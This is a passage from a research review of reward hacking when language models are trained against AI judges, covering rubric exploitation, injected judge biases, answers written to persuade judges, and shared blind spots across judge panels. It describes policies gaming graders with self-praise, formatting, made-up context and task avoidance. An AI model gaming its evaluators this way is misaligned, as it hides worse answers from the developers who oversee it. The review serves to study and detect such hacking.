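| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, a developer who checked with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have reported near-total success, while one who checked with GPT-5.6-luna would have reported failure. Neither model supplied any training signal. Two held-out judges can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether training helped at all, and the scores don't show which judge to believe.

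A judge from the same family as the training judge also found that the medical policy had become worse on the consensus criteria, but by a smaller amount. Before training, this judge passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on about a quarter of those criteria. After training, that happened on nearly half. This pattern would be expected if the two related judges share errors.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disagrees with Mahmoud and colleagues about the cause. It attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed diagnosis with several easy extras. The paper tested this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the change in reward. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase raised it by about one. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it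 by only 0.9.

They also regrouped the same criteria, word for word, so that the policy earned credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Training on this version recovered about a third of the lost score on the consensus criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone was not the problem. Their full method, which adds to each group a condition that cancels its credit, reached 36.8, 10.8 points better than ordinary rubric training but far below the untrained model's 54.1. They point out that the untrained model's cautious answers failed most of the criteria for individual prompts.

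An industrial case suggests that a missing criterion can matter more than the choice of judge. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026) trained a model to write job-search queries and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a held-out judge because the training judge might overstate gains. One policy had trained on an early rubric with no penalty for copying a user's profile word for word. Under the improved rubric, the held-out judge scored this policy −0.646, compared with about 0.6 for a policy trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The training judge, Qwen3-8B, scored it −0.815 under the improved rubric, so it detected the failure as clearly as the held-out judge did once it had the right criterion.

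### Reading two curves

Yang and colleagues graded answers throughout training, because a single comparison at the end can't show whether a low score from the reference judge reflects worse answers or only stricter grading. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with gpt-4o-mini as the training judge. They then graded it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult prompts, with both gpt-4o-mini and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The training judge's score climbed to 72%. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. In a separate run on science, the reference judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

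Yang and colleagues rely on the two curves moving in opposite directions, which a fixed bias in either judge can't produce. They never interpret the size of the gap between 72% and 31%, because Claude may simply be stricter about crediting a criterion.

The curves could still diverge if the reference judge's bias mattered more as the policy changed. If Claude dislikes headings and lists, for instance, its score would fall as the policy used more of them, even if the answers were just as useful to a reader. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science prompts every one ran to the length limit. Claude's taste can't easily explain why answers ran until they were cut off. The share of criteria Claude passed also varied with the kind of content they asked for. For example, it was 41.9%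 for comparisons and 59.5% for examples.

### What dropping criteria changed

Yang and colleagues suspected that the policy could exploit the rubric because the reward used the same criteria at every step. For example, opening with a bulleted summary earns credit for good organisation on every prompt, whatever the answer contains. Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores stay comparable, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

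| Training of the 8-billion-parameter policy | Training reward, medicine | Reference score, medicine: peak, then late average | Training reward, science | Reference score, science: peak, then late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 98.0 | 31.2, 28.2 | 94.8 | 67.5, 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 97.8 | 30.9, 29.2 | 96.3 | 69.4, 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 97.6 | 31.5, 30.1 | 95.7 | 69.8, 57.4 |

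Dropping criteria barely changed the policies' peak quality. It reduced the later decline but didn't prevent it. On science, the reference score fell by 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. A developer watching only the training reward could hardly have told the three policies apart in medicine, and could have concluded that dropping criteria did slight harm.

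In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a lower average score late in training than using the full rubric. So did POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. The paper suggests that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

The improvements in medicine are small enough to be chance. At 4 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues report that dropping half of the criteria raised the late reference score from 23.2 to 26.2. They ran that setting twice, and the other run scored 23.1, no better than training on the full rubric. They also tested block dropout, which removes similarly worded criteria together, and report that it scored 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in this setting, but that figure uses the weaker of the two ordinary runs. In the earlier run of each method, block dropout scored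 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout. The gains in science, up to 7 points and positive at all three policy sizes, are better supported, although each comes from a single run.

### A judge with a known bias

In all of these studies, the reference judge's errors remain unknown. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by adding a known bias to the training judge. Its environment, CHERRL, adds together the outputs of two judges. One grades the answer against the rubric, and the other only checks for a chosen feature and gives a bonus of 0.5 if it is present. The four features were particular words, a particular format, a friendly closing phrase, and praise by the policy for its own answer. Subtracting the bonus gives the score without the injected bias, so the researchers know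 exactly how much of a rise that bias caused.

Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on two datasets, one of instruction following and one of medical conversations. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus, while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two, it did not learn to collect the bonus, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the policy to find.

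The policy began exploiting the bias as early as step 68, for friendly closings in medicine, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. Self-praise was more common in poor answers than in good ones during the first 60 steps on both datasets, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Friendly closings and the rewarded words were about as common in good answers as in poor ones over those 60 steps, and the policy exploited them within about 120 steps.

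The covariances from the derivation give the same prediction. If b is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, the share of answers that contain it grows at the rate Cov(b, Q) + 0.5 Var(b), where Q is the score without the bonus. A feature that tends to accompany good answers spreads along with them. When the feature is very rare, both terms are close to zero and it hardly spreads. Six runs are too few to confirm the rule, but it suggests that a judge's most dangerous biases are towards things good answers already do, such as giving a fuller explanation.

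The injected biases also reduced scores on HealthBench, a separate test. The untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained without an injected bias scored 47.4. Models trained with a bias towards friendly closings or particular words kept some of that gain, scoring 43.2 and 44.4, but the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, however, the instruction-following policy that learned self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after training without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's held-out judge happened to favour habits the policy had mistakenly learned from its training judge.

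The researchers also built an agent that searches the training logs for the start of exploitation without access to the unbiased score. Across the six runs, its estimates fell outside their reference ranges by a total of 11 steps, and it cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor, which read a few answers at each of 16 steps without comparing the steps in detail, missed three runs. Exploitation was easier to find by comparing early answers with late ones than by reading any one answer closely.

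CHERRL is a controlled test, and its "clean" score is free only of the injected bias. Both judges are the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, so both scores still contain its ordinary errors. The bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is also much larger than most real biases would be, although smaller and larger bonuses gave a similar ordering of the biases.

### One run in sixteen

A reference judge is unnecessary when the questions have known answers. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) was testing combinations of rewards on four models and accidentally produced a case that shows how far a judge's score can be from the truth. One of the rewards came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with the correct answers. GPT-4o also graded the policies on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions that was not used in training. In one of the 16 runs, GPT-4o's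 SimpleQA score for a Qwen3-4B policy trained only on HotpotQA rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps.

Su then checked whether the responses contained the correct answer or its main words, using a fixed sample of 150 questions from the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% passed the word check. For the untrained model, GPT-4o accepted 5.3% and 8.0% passed the word check, so the gain from training was 26 points by GPT-4o's judgment and about zero by word matching. (The post doesn't explain why the judged score was 31.3% on this sample and about 95% on the training curve.) Word matching can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but it would have to miss a great many to account for the difference.

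GPT-4o accepted wrong answers even though it was given the correct one each time. When Su repeated the grading five times, the score stayed between 32.0% and 34.0%, which rules out random noise that a second grading would remove. The policy had learned to write longer responses with headings, bullet points and sections labelled as key context, some of which were made up.

To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o rewrite responses in a more structured style without changing the answer, then graded them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When GPT-5 did the rewriting, the untrained model scored 20.0%, while the exploiting policy's score fell from 31.3% to 30.0%, perhaps because it had little left to gain from formatting. The test isn't conclusive, because a rewriting model that knows the correct answer might add it, and Su doesn't report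 whether the rewritten responses contained the correct answer more often.

Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that tells the judge to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because the problem appeared in only one of 16 runs with the old prompt. The new judge is also used for both training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit it would look like an unexpectedly good result. Su caught the original case because the score was implausibly high, and a five-point rise on the same test would probably have been reported as a real improvement.

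### How far these findings reach

These experiments cover a narrow range of models. All the policies were trained with GRPO, nearly all were Qwen models, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. The training judges they exploited most were cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini. Larger policies and stronger judges could change the result in either direction, since a more capable policy may find subtler errors in the judge, while a better judge makes fewer errors.

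The studies also can't show how common the problem is. Researchers who write about exploited judges choose settings where they expect to find exploitation, and Su wrote up a run because it looked strange. The unexploited cases (fifteen of Su's runs, two of the CHERRL runs, and the steady exploitation rates under GPT-OSS-120B) suggest that training against a judge doesn't always inflate the score by much.

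Most settings had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues estimated how much their figures would vary with different test prompts but lacked the resources to repeat the training. The two dropout runs differed by 3.1 points, which indicates how much results can vary between training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the exception, and its main medical result held in all three seeds and at both policy sizes.

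The larger uncertainty is how accurate the reference judges are. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' marks with those of medical and science experts on answers from older GPT-4 models. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to matching the experts' passes and their fails. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the strong training judge was about as accurate as the panel that checked it. GPT-4o-mini scored only a few points lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, yet the whole panel rejected most of the new credits it gave late in training. A judge that is slightly less accurate on ordinary answers can be much less accurate on the answers a policy learns to write.

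As the best-of-16 example showed, a reference judge can be useful without being more accurate than the training judge, but its errors have to differ. GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both of Mahmoud and colleagues' training judges. If it shares their errors, the panel would fail to reject some wrong credits, and the true exploitation rates would be higher than measured. Other studies have used reference judges more closely related to the training judge. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained their judges on labels and reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies.

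A fall in the reference judge's score is better evidence about answer quality than a rise. Errors shared with the training judge would push the two scores in the same direction, so if the reference score falls while the training judge's score rises, it does so despite those errors. A rise in the reference score may mean that the answers are better, or that the policy has learned to exploit errors common to both judges.

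## Errors that also deceive a second judge

In the cases described so far, the reference judges' scores fell while the training judge's score rose, which warned the developer of a problem. If both scores rise, the answers may still be getting worse, and the developer gets no warning. In two studies from 2026, policies learned errors that other judges also rewarded. The researchers found the problem in one study by reading the answers, and in the other by checking them against known solutions.

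### When the reference judge's score rises too

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason before scoring make better training judges than those that score straight away. Their reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as training judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as well as its scores (distillation), and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for scoring close to GPT-OSS-120B.

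The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The training judge and GPT-OSS-120B each scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The researchers also tried four strengths of a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and none prevented the fall.

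With the distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the score from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising along with the training judge's. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who compared the two curves would have seen no divergence and would probably have called the runs a success.

The researchers then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy that had trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. The answers consistently avoided the user's task and included text meant to persuade a judge that they deserved a high score. GPT-OSS-120B gave them high scores, although its grading prompt already described answers crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this behaviour, but the answers still received high scores.

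### The same policy under GPT-4.1

Liu and colleagues also tested the Llama policy on the second version of Arena-Hard. That version uses different prompts, compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time, and has a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the 250 creative-writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6%, where 50% means parity with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. On the 500 harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, the policy scored 39.1% against a baseline of o3-mini.

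The study doesn't list the untrained policy's scores, so the size of the gain on Arena-Hard is unknown. For comparison, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters scored 36.4% on creative writing and 8.2% on the harder prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model that avoids the task should not outscore it.

The researchers trained another Llama policy against a reasoning judge that compared two answers. It also learned to write text aimed at the judge, and it scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on the harder prompts. The benchmark's adjustment for style lowered these scores to 90.8% and 86.2%, which still left the policy level with o3.

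The Arena-Hard result may not be independent confirmation, even though its judge, GPT-4.1, had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same developer, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share more errors than unrelated models do. Arena-Hard also supports Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are clearer and its results more stable, and they report no grades from Gemini 2.5. Their study therefore can't show whether the answers would also have deceived a judge from another company.

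The two Qwen policies did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard, and the researchers attribute this to differences between the base models.

### What distillation passed on

Liu and colleagues trained and compared more judges to find out why the reasoning judges gave such different results. The table shows each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 for perfect agreement.

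| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's score for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | Falls |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Falls |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Falls |
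| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well, but only training against the distilled one produced policies that GPT-OSS-120B kept rating higher. So a judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers did not predict whether GPT-OSS-120B would detect exploitation of that judge.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a training judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective. Given what the Llama policy's answers contained, distillation may also have copied GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses into the training judge, so that a policy that learned to exploit the training judge could exploit GPT-OSS-120B as well. Without distillation, the policies exploited errors that GPT-OSS-120B did not share, so the exploitation was visible in its scores.

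Other results in the study fit this reading. An unmodified Qwen3-4B model, used as a reasoning judge, quickly gave higher scores to the policies trained against it, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B improved only slightly. GPT-OSS-120B penalized policies more heavily when their judges had been distilled from short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982. Policies trained against a distilled judge with only 1.7 billion parameters also eventually declined, perhaps because such a small model copies its teacher badly.

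But the same results could also arise because a judge that reasons well may resist simple tricks, so a policy trained against it earns reward only from tricks strong enough to work on most judges. That would explain the high marks from GPT-4.1, which was not used to train any of the training judges. Grading the answers with a capable judge from another developer would help distinguish the two explanations.

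### A check against hidden answers

Reading 100 answers was enough to expose a policy that avoided the task. Wrong answers to a maths problem are harder to spot, and Zhou built an automatic check for them, the hidden ground-truth audit. It works on questions with known answers, and it has three rules:

- The audit questions come from a separate set that the policy never trains on.
- The known answers appear in no prompt, for either the policy or the judge.
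- The result of the check never enters the reward.

A program compares each final answer with the known one, and the audit tracks the judge's pass rate, the true accuracy and the false-positive rate during training. If the pass rate rises but accuracy does not, the judge is overstating the gain. A developer who trains on essays can't audit them this way, and could only add some questions with known answers alongside the essays.

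In the experiment on grade-school maths described earlier, the pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. This took only five rounds of training, each with 128 questions, four sampled answers per question, and at most 96 updates. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so the policy hadn't simply learned to pad its answers.

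*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found the same pattern with a different method. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on GSM8K against separate, fixed judges. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, held-out accuracy never rose by more than 0.04, although the judge accepted more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded its acceptance rate. One accepted solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

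When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054. The smaller policy still showed no detectable gain, so its flat accuracy may be due to the short training rather than the judge.

### How much of the inflation a new judge removes

Zhou had other judges score the answers the Qwen3-4B policy wrote before and after it trained on its own verdicts. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted. The last column gives an estimate of how much each judge's overall pass rate rose, calculated by applying the pass-rate identity to Zhou's figures, with accuracy averaged over three runs.

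| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Estimated rise in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.05 |
| All of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.07 |

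Accuracy did not improve, so every rise in the last column is inflation. Using a larger judge from the same family removed between almost none and a quarter of the inflation. Judges from other families removed more, about 40% for Gemma and about three-quarters for Llama. Scores from each of these judges would still have shown an improvement that didn't exist.

The Llama figure is probably too favourable, because the table comes from the mildest of three runs. Averaged over all three, the panel in the bottom row accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training. A panel that requires unanimity can't accept more than its strictest member, so Llama must have accepted at least that share on average, compared with 56.8% in the run shown. The panel's pass rate rose by an average of about 0.17, three-quarters of the average rise under the training judge.

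Zhou calls the accepted errors a blind spot that all the judges share. Much of it existed before training, as the second column shows, but training enlarged it. After training, all three families accepted the policy's answer in 255 cases where they had not all accepted its earlier answer. In 117 of those cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

The errors also carried over in the other direction. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and had Qwen3-4B score the results. In two runs where Gemma's pass rate rose, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B accepted rose from 35% to 62% and 64%. In a run where Gemma's pass rate did not rise, Qwen3-4B accepted 31%.

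Wang measured less transfer, using Llama-3.2-3B to judge wrong answers that had deceived Qwen2.5 judges of three sizes. Transfer was the increase in the share of wrong answers that Llama accepted, divided by the largest increase possible. A value of 0 means that Llama accepted wrong answers no more often than before training, and 1 means that it accepted them all. For answers that had deceived the smallest judge, transfer was 0.05 with one policy and −0.18 with the other. For answers that had deceived the larger two, it was between 0.07 and 0.36, although the answer-checking program misread some correct answers as wrong, which affects the figures for the largest judge.

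The studies suggest that transfer depends on how the two judges are related and how strong the training judge is. In Liu and colleagues' study, errors transferred from a distilled judge to its teacher, but errors from undistilled judges did not. In Zhou's study, errors transferred almost undiminished to a slightly larger model of the same family and only partly to other families. Wang's result suggests that errors that deceive a weak judge may deceive only that judge. Wang also found that, within each model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers at the end of training. A stronger training judge may therefore produce less inflation, but a larger share of the remaining inflation may carry over to the second judge. No single experiment has varied both factors at once.

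### Why voting may not help

A developer could use several judges and accept an answer only if all of them do. In Zhou's mildest run, a panel of three judges still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, compared with the 47% it would have accepted if the judges had erred independently. Under this rule, the panel also went from rejecting about a quarter of the correct answers to rejecting over a third.

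Zhou gives a mathematical argument that no ordinary voting rule can solve the problem. Suppose that each wrong answer has a plausibility s, and let q(s) be the probability that a given judge accepts it. The argument assumes that:

- every judge responds to the same s, and is at least as likely to accept an answer when s is higher;
- once s is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent of one another;
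- the voting rule is monotone, meaning that if one judge switches from rejecting an answer to accepting it, the panel never switches from accepting to rejecting;
- the panel accepts an answer whenever every judge does.

Majority voting, unanimity and weighted votes without negative weights are all monotone. No judge becomes less likely to accept as s rises, so the panel doesn't either. The panel accepts whenever all its judges do, which happens with a probability equal to the product of their values of q(s), so its acceptance rate is at least that product. If training finds wrong answers that each of three judges accepts 95% of the time, any such panel accepts them at least 85.7% of the time.

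The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the judges share a single signal. If one judge responds to something that the others ignore, such as whether the sums add up, a policy could raise s without getting that judge to accept its wrong answers. Under a unanimity rule, one judge that keeps rejecting wrong answers is enough to protect the panel. The correlations between the judges' verdicts on wrong answers, measured at 0.29 to 0.38, show that the judges respond to some of the same things, but they are low enough that the judges could also respond to many signals they don't share. The argument also doesn't establish that training will find answers that deceive every judge.

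Zhou tested using the unanimous verdict of three judges as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. Adding judges to the reward trained the policy to satisfy all of them and left fewer independent judges to check the result.

A panel's value also depends on which judges are in it. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models made it equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, up from 1.9. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. The mixed panel may still be better for measuring a gain, because its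 members' errors overlap less. But Hossain and colleagues used existing answers and trained no policy against the judges, so this advantage may disappear under optimisation.

### Where the gap stayed small

As explained earlier, a judge's pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. Zhou calculates this limit from the accuracy before training and compares it with the gap afterwards:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
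|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short answers to GSM8K | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers to GSM8K | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, step-by-step answers to maths problems | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, which it would not be if it were calculated from accuracy measured at the same time as the gap, because no pass rate can exceed 1. The table tests whether accuracy stays roughly constant during training, so that the starting accuracy sets the limit, and whether the gap comes close to that limit. The gap came close only when the policy was usually wrong.

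The bound limits the whole gap, including the part that existed before training. Because of that part, training could add only about 0.28 in the main experiment, and it added most of that.

On TruthfulQA the judge's pass rate ended slightly below the true accuracy. Inflation was also weaker when Llama-3.1-8B was both the policy and its own judge. That judge accepted only 13% of the policy's wrong answers before training, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B, so training probably had few accepted errors to reinforce. With Gemma as policy and judge, two of five runs showed no inflation. In the other three, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no significant change in accuracy. Whether the policy learns to give wrong answers that the judge accepts seems to depend partly on chance, so a developer can't conclude from one run without inflation that a judge is safe to train against.

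Zhou suggests estimating the risk before training by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate. This product ranked the settings in roughly the order in which they later went wrong.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to have protected the policy mainly by making it more accurate. On recent programming problems, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters solved only 30% even when it could reason freely. Before any training or selection, it passed its own solutions at a rate 27.5 percentage points higher than that. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) also let their policy reason, but on competition-style maths problems that it could not yet solve reliably. The policy was in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the training judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about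 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. So the small effect in Zhou's step-by-step test, a single run on fairly easy problems, doesn't carry over to every policy that reasons.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou changed the judge's instructions, telling Qwen3-4B to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was unsure. On 128 test questions, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

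Zhou then made the judge write its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could see the policy's answer throughout. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted in this small sample. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B also improved when it had to answer first, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

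A judge that works out its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on the questions the policy gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when working alone, which puts the limit near 7%. Under the careful-checking prompt, the false-positive rate was ten times that limit, so the judge can't have been reaching its answers independently of the one it was shown. A developer can test any judge of this kind the same way, by comparing its error rate when it solves the questions alone with its false-positive rate.

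Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% afterwards, and it accepted 97% of correct ones. Zhou also used this judge's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs on the smaller sample, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented inflation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

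These results come from favourable conditions. The short answer format limited the policy's accuracy to about 20%, while the same model could solve 93% of the problems as judge. In ordinary training, a judge of similar ability is more likely to fail on the questions the policy gets wrong, and the two may make the same mistakes. Extra room to reason may also explain part of the improvement. In the repeat with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer had 2,048 tokens and could reason first.

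In the best-of-16 programming test described earlier, Zhou made an 8-billion-parameter judge write its own solution first, which reduced the gap between its pass rate and the true success rate from 0.378 to 0.227. For a less capable 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one, and a gap above 0.2 remained. Wang did not test the method, so its effect on a judge that the model was trained against with GRPO is unknown.

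The method in its strict form also needs questions with one answer that a program can match. A judge that solves a maths problem first can compare final numbers, but a judge that writes its own essay first has nothing exact to compare, because two good essays on the same subject share no final answer. Zhou suggests that for open-ended tasks a judge might commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests before it reads the answer, but leaves this to future work. With the kind of prompts that Liu and colleagues used, someone found the exploit by reading the answers.

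## What human raters find

For open-ended tasks, the most direct check on a judge's score is to have people read the answers. Several studies have paid raters to do this for policies trained on AI feedback. In some, the raters clearly preferred the trained policy, and in one they saw no improvement where AI judges' scores had shown a large one. Training can also teach a policy to exploit raters' errors, so raters may approve of answers that aren't good.

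### A policy that graded its own training

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write research plans. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote up to three research goals from each published paper, with a rubric for each goal listing what a good plan must contain. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked the best goal for each paper and cut its rubric to ten items. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on 6,872 machine-learning goals, and a frozen copy of the untrained model graded its plans. This grader credited a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, on matters such as specific detail, overlooked flaws and efficient use of effort. The reward was the share of items credited, with a penalty for plans over 750 words because early runs had produced much longer ones.

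The score given by the frozen copy kept rising throughout training. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade plans on a validation set, and from about step 120 its score diverged from the copy's. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect led the copy to score them too highly. The copy's marks for efficiency rose while Claude's fell. The researchers chose the checkpoint from step 100 for their final tests.

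They then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare this policy's plans with the untrained policy's on 100 held-out goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes for each judgment. The experts preferred the trained policy's plan in 70% of judgments, with a margin of error of about 5 points. On a 10-point scale, its plans averaged 7.89, against 7.31 for the untrained policy's.

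The experts also compared the plans on five narrower questions:

| Which plan... | Trained policy's share |
|---|---|
| better addresses the requirements of the goal? | 77.1% |
| would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The low result on feasibility fits the fall in Claude's marks for efficiency, a problem that the frozen copy had missed. In the experts' judgment the policy had improved, but it had also learned to write overcomplicated plans, even at a checkpoint from before the two overall scores diverged. Length probably explains little of the experts' preference, because the untrained policy also kept to the 750-word format more than 99% of the time.

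The experts saw no plans from later in training, so their verdict can't confirm that quality stopped rising near step 120. They also judged the plans on paper, and nobody carried them out.

### Three model judges on the same pair of policies

The researchers gave a similar comparison to a jury of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 had also supplied the scores used to choose which checkpoint to keep, so it had already influenced the policy it was judging.

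| Judge | Preferred the trained policy | Agreed with the experts' majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 62.2% | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.8% | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | | 69.2% | 0.30 |
| Experts | 70.0% | | |

The judges' win rates may cover more goals than the experts' 100, so small differences in that column mean little. But the differences between judges are large. Relying on Gemini alone would have overstated the experts' preference by 10 points, and relying on Claude alone would have suggested that training achieved almost nothing.

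Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is 0 when two raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The jury's kappa of 0.297 is low, although the jury agreed with the experts on more than two-thirds of the goals. The correction is large because the trained policy usually won. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained policy's plan on every goal, the majority of three would have preferred that plan on about 78% of goals. A judge that always picked the trained policy would then have agreed with the experts more often than any of these judges did, and its kappa would have been 0.

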